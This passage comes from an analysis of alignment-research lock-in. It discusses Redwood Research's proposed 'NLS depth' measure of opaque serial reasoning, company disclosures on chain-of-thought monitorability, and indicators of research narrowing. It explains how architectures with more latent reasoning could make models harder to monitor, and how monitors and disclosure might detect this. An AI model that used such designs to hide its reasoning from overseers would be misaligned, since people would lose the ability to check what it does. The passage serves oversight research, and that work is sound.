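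Neither assumption is extreme, and the model leaves out other advantages of working on language models. Language models already cause harm that alignment research could reduce, and researchers learn from mistakes faster on systems they can test. Trustworthy language models could also help align their successors, which would count in the model as a high value of *t*.

I find no comparable advantage for a large hedge on a specific successor.

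The case for hedging is stronger for a philanthropic funder, because AI companies already pay for a great deal of alignment research on their own models. Suppose companies spend 100 units on the current paradigm and a philanthropic funder has another 100 to spend. If the current paradigm has the original 70% chance of being the one that matters, the funder should put 79 units into the hedge when nothing transfers, and 39 when *t* is 0.36, the point at which a sole funder would stop hedging. Even if that chance is 90%, a tenth of the work transfers, and hedging is half as productive, the funder should still put 17 units into the hedge.

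These figures assume the companies' work is good enough to have used up the easiest gains. If success takes three times as much effort, the hedge at 70% odds falls from 79 units to 36 with no transfer, and from 39 units to zero when *t* is 0.36. A philanthropic funder therefore has to judge how far the companies' own research is likely to get before deciding how much of its money to spend elsewhere.

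## Measures that would show lock-in early

A funder who reserves money for a new paradigm has to notice it in time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why people usually notice too late. While a technology is new, they could change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and investments have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, engineers discovered the weakness of emergency cooling in light-water reactors only after utilities had ordered dozens of them.

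Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover early and correct easily, rather than rely on better forecasts. For alignment research, this means checking whether AI developers are leaving the current paradigm and whether alignment researchers could follow them. Lock-in would do little damage if the paradigm lasted or if researchers could rebuild their methods in weeks. Published papers contain most signs of an inflexible field, but most signs of a new paradigm are inside AI companies.

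### Reporting new architectures before release

Outsiders first heard from an anonymous source that Astra used looping, two days before OpenAI published the model's system card. By then it was too late to influence the design. Redwood Research's proposal, published a week later, would have companies report on such designs while they are still research projects.

The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Companies would regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depth across these models, and outside evaluators would verify it. Redwood Research thinks the evaluators could do this without seeing the architecture, through interviews with employees and a way for employees to report false statements. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but verification relies on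 employees who know enough about the design to recognise a false figure.

One reason for including prototypes is that a company loses less by dropping a design early, as Collingridge would have argued. But a new paradigm may start out weaker than established models, as technology B did in Arthur's example, and the capability threshold would then keep it out of the reports until a company had scaled it up. The proposal partly addresses this by also having companies show how much they are investing in architectures that allow more latent reasoning, for instance as a share of their research computing and staff. A rise in that share from 1% to 20% could give an earlier warning than any measurement of a finished model.

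Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures might make its models harder to monitor and what evidence would show that they don't. Settling this in advance helps because a company that has already spent heavily on a design has a reason to find the evidence reassuring.

### NLS depth

To report opaque serial depth, companies need a rule for which steps in a computation count as readable. Redwood Research proposed one in September and set it out more fully in a November paper. It calls the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

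1. Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at that step, such as text, code or images.
2. Developers have not since widened the range of things the step can output. A model that passes on a blend of "cat" and "dog" instead of choosing a word fails this condition.
3. Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data. A system that translated its internal numbers into paragraphs and back again would fail, because the paragraphs would be a code for the numbers.

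Backpropagation must also never pass through the step, because training could then turn the output into whatever signal was most useful to the next layer, whether or not people could understand it.

These conditions concern the design and the training recipe, not what the model ends up writing. A company can therefore calculate NLS depth before it trains the model, when changing the design is still cheap. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a maximum text length of *S* tokens, the paper gives this approximation:

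NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

The logarithms, each rounded up, come from adding numbers in pairs, so doubling the length of a list adds only one step. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a maximum length of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width to 16,384 numbers raises this only to 5,580, but running all the layers twice at the original width raises it to 10,680. If the model instead fed its internal numbers back in for 1,000 steps, the depth would exceed five million.

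Redwood Research estimates from the trend in open models that ordinary scaling increases NLS depth by about 22% a year, doubling it every three to four years, so a sudden doubling would stand out. Redwood Research thinks Astra might be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, which is compatible with Pachocki's comparison to GPT-4. To make such statements easier to interpret, Redwood Research wants companies to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

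NLS depth excludes ordinary post-training by design, so a model whose chain of thought drifted into gibberish during reinforcement learning would score the same as before. It also doesn't measure the effect of better pretraining, which OpenAI found can make models harder to monitor. A model that kept updating its weights between conversations would score no higher than one with frozen weights, even though continual learning might invalidate more safety evaluations than looping would. If many agents exchanged internal numbers instead of text, NLS depth might rise only a little while hidden computation rose enormously. For that case, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation done without a readable message.

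The measure can also give false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers runs two long chains of arithmetic on 16 numbers. Together, these chains account for about 12,200 steps, but they contain no learned parameters and are too simple to hide any reasoning. DiffusionGemma also counts as deep because it passes lists of numbers between drafts, even though Engels and colleagues could interpret most of what those lists contained. Conversely, a diffusion model that passed on only tokens would count as shallow, though Redwood Research suspects that its reasoning would still be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

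NLS depth is therefore a good warning sign of one kind of departure from the current paradigm, the move away from reasoning in text. Redwood Research's proposal includes a second measure that could detect some other kinds. Evaluators would test how well a model performs without a chain of thought and check whether this ability had grown faster than expected from its overall ability. This test could detect the effects of training as well as architecture, but it requires a trained model.

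### What companies disclose now

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. They looked for five things:

- access for outside experts to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture
- how readable the chain of thought is
- whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning
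- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

All three companies fully disclosed the last item and partly disclosed the other four. They disclosed less than this suggests, because "partial" can mean a single kind of task or a summary in place of the data. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't compare the results directly, and they mostly run the tests themselves, so outsiders can't easily check the results. The grades are the judgement of two researchers working from public documents, and Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators inside the companies.

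The July version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asked for outside access to chains of thought. Davies and Bearman added a request about architecture after the dispute over Astra. This suggests that people designing early warnings can learn what to watch for after the event has already happened.

Companies have been more open about test results than about architecture. Several gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to raw chains of thought in a pilot study. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access if a specific safety question requires it. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic would "generally seek" to share architectural information with evaluators when highly relevant to a risk assessment, but worries about leaks. The Frontier Model Forum recommended in January 2026 that developers publish monitorability evaluations. It declined to recommend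 publishing raw chains of thought, because developers might feel pressure to make them presentable. None of these positions commits a company to report regularly on its internal prototypes.

Disclosure also does not guarantee that anyone will change course. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, drew heavy criticism and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. They describe a stricter proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who want developers to show that any move away from the chain of thought leaves monitorability intact. This would put the burden of proof on the developer while it could still choose another design.

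### Whether AI research is narrowing

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tried to measure whether AI research as a whole is losing variety. They started from 1.84 million papers posted to a preprint archive by August 2020 and picked out those about AI. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 of these as too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways.

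One measure is balance, or how evenly papers are spread over topics. A standard way to calculate it is to sum the squares of the topics' shares. Four equal topics score 0.25. If one of them grows to 70% of papers and the others shrink to 10% each, the score rises to 0.52, indicating more concentrated research. A second measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, depends only on how different the topics are from one another, so it would not change in this example. The third, Rao-Stirling diversity, combines shares with differences and falls when a few similar topics come to make up most of the papers.

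Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even though 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study ends before ChatGPT's release, and some companies may have kept their more applied work private.

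The choice of measure matters for alignment. In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of papers on agent foundations barely changed while the field grew enormously. A measure of balance would show this topic almost disappearing, while Weitzman's would show almost no change. Balance indicates how many researchers would have to switch topics if the neglected one became important, while Weitzman's measure is closer to indicating whether anyone is left to teach them.

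A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the words in papers directly instead of sorting papers into topics. It covers 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measures the distance between pairs from the same discipline and year, where 0 means identical mixtures of words and 1 means no words in common. In computer science, the average distance fell at an almost constant rate over the whole period, though slightly more slowly after 2021, while in mathematics and physics it stayed flat. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall to researchers gathering around deep learning and generative AI, a trend that began well before ChatGPT.

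Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to be growing more alike, especially after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 of these stock terms, the trend became much closer to those in mathematics and physics. Computer science papers have also become more standardised, with the share that follow a common seven-section order rising from 1% to 19%. The team inspected the most common terms in computer science and concluded that the topics really were converging, but they report results with stock terms removed only for the health and life sciences. Standardised formats could therefore explain some of the measured narrowing in computer science.

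Neither study can establish lock-in. Klinger and colleagues studied only the first two steps of the sequence they describe, in which a flawed design gains momentum, variety falls, and people later regret it. The figures would also be the same whether researchers concentrate on deep learning because it works best or because they are stuck with it.

### Indicators for alignment research

Whether alignment researchers could follow a change of paradigm depends on how well their work transfers to other kinds of AI. The easiest measure of this to collect is the share of alignment papers that test their claims on only one architecture. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract information from AI papers, including which models and datasets the papers use. A similar program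 could list the models in each alignment paper, and Raschka's catalogues could supply the architectures of many of the open models.

Counting models instead of architectures would overstate the breadth of research. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, for example, covers 32 models, but their architectures are similar. The share of papers that use only transformers can also rise while the field becomes better prepared for a different paradigm. If 950 of 1,000 papers used only transformers one year and 2,910 of 3,000 did a few years later, the share would rise from 95% to 97%, but the number of papers that used other architectures would also rise, from 50 to 90. And if funders rewarded a low share, researchers could lower it by adding a superficial experiment on a small recurrent network to every paper.

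A more direct test is how often results replicate on another architecture. Only scattered cases exist so far, such as steering vectors on Mamba and sparse autoencoders on diffusion models. Researchers chose these methods partly because they seemed likely to work, and failures are less likely to be published. A fair test would select published results at random, define success in advance, and try to replicate them on open recurrent and diffusion models.

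A test of whether alignment results replicate on non-transformer systems would need a large sample. If 21 of 30 results replicated, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so a repeat two years later would detect only a large change. The success rate may also be misleadingly high, because the available test systems closely resemble transformers. Each replication would have to check both that a method, such as a questionnaire for measuring flattery, runs on the new system and that it still measures the right thing.

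Researchers can compare the time they need to rebuild a tool with the warning they get. Suppose a new design goes from first prototype to dangerous model in 18 months, and a tool takes 21 months to rebuild. If researchers hear of the prototype at once, the tool will be ready three months late. If companies report every six months and the prototype is built just after a report, the tool will be ready nine months late. More frequent reporting would shorten the delay, but in this example only faster rebuilding could eliminate it.

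The historical rebuilding times depend heavily on the starting date. Preference training took about two years to reach GPT-2, counting from Christiano's first attempt on text in 2017, but only about seven months counting from GPT-2's release in February 2019. The circuits approach reached transformers 21 months after *Zoom In*, but more than four years after the transformer's invention. An average of these times is too optimistic because it leaves out tools that nobody rebuilt. But a long delay may only mean that few people were trying, and AI coding assistants could make past delays a poor guide to future ones.

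The last indicator is the number of rules and safety cases that assume readable reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines one that argues that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, and that monitoring can detect any that the chain of thought adds. Constantin reports that, under the EU's code of practice, monitorability reports are filed with the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Researchers could compile a list from published company policies, system cards and regulations, though companies may keep many safety cases private.

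A simple count of commitments would treat very different ones as equal. A duty to report on monitorability makes it only slightly harder to switch paradigms, while a rule that forbids release without a readable chain of thought could make it much harder. Some of that difficulty may be intended, since a government might want to keep developers from adopting a design nobody can monitor. Rules that depend on readable reasoning without stating it, as American reactor rules depended on water cooling, are more worrying. Schulz's safety case states its assumption, so a developer whose new model could do dangerous things without writing out its reasoning would fail the first part of the case and know that it needed a different argument.
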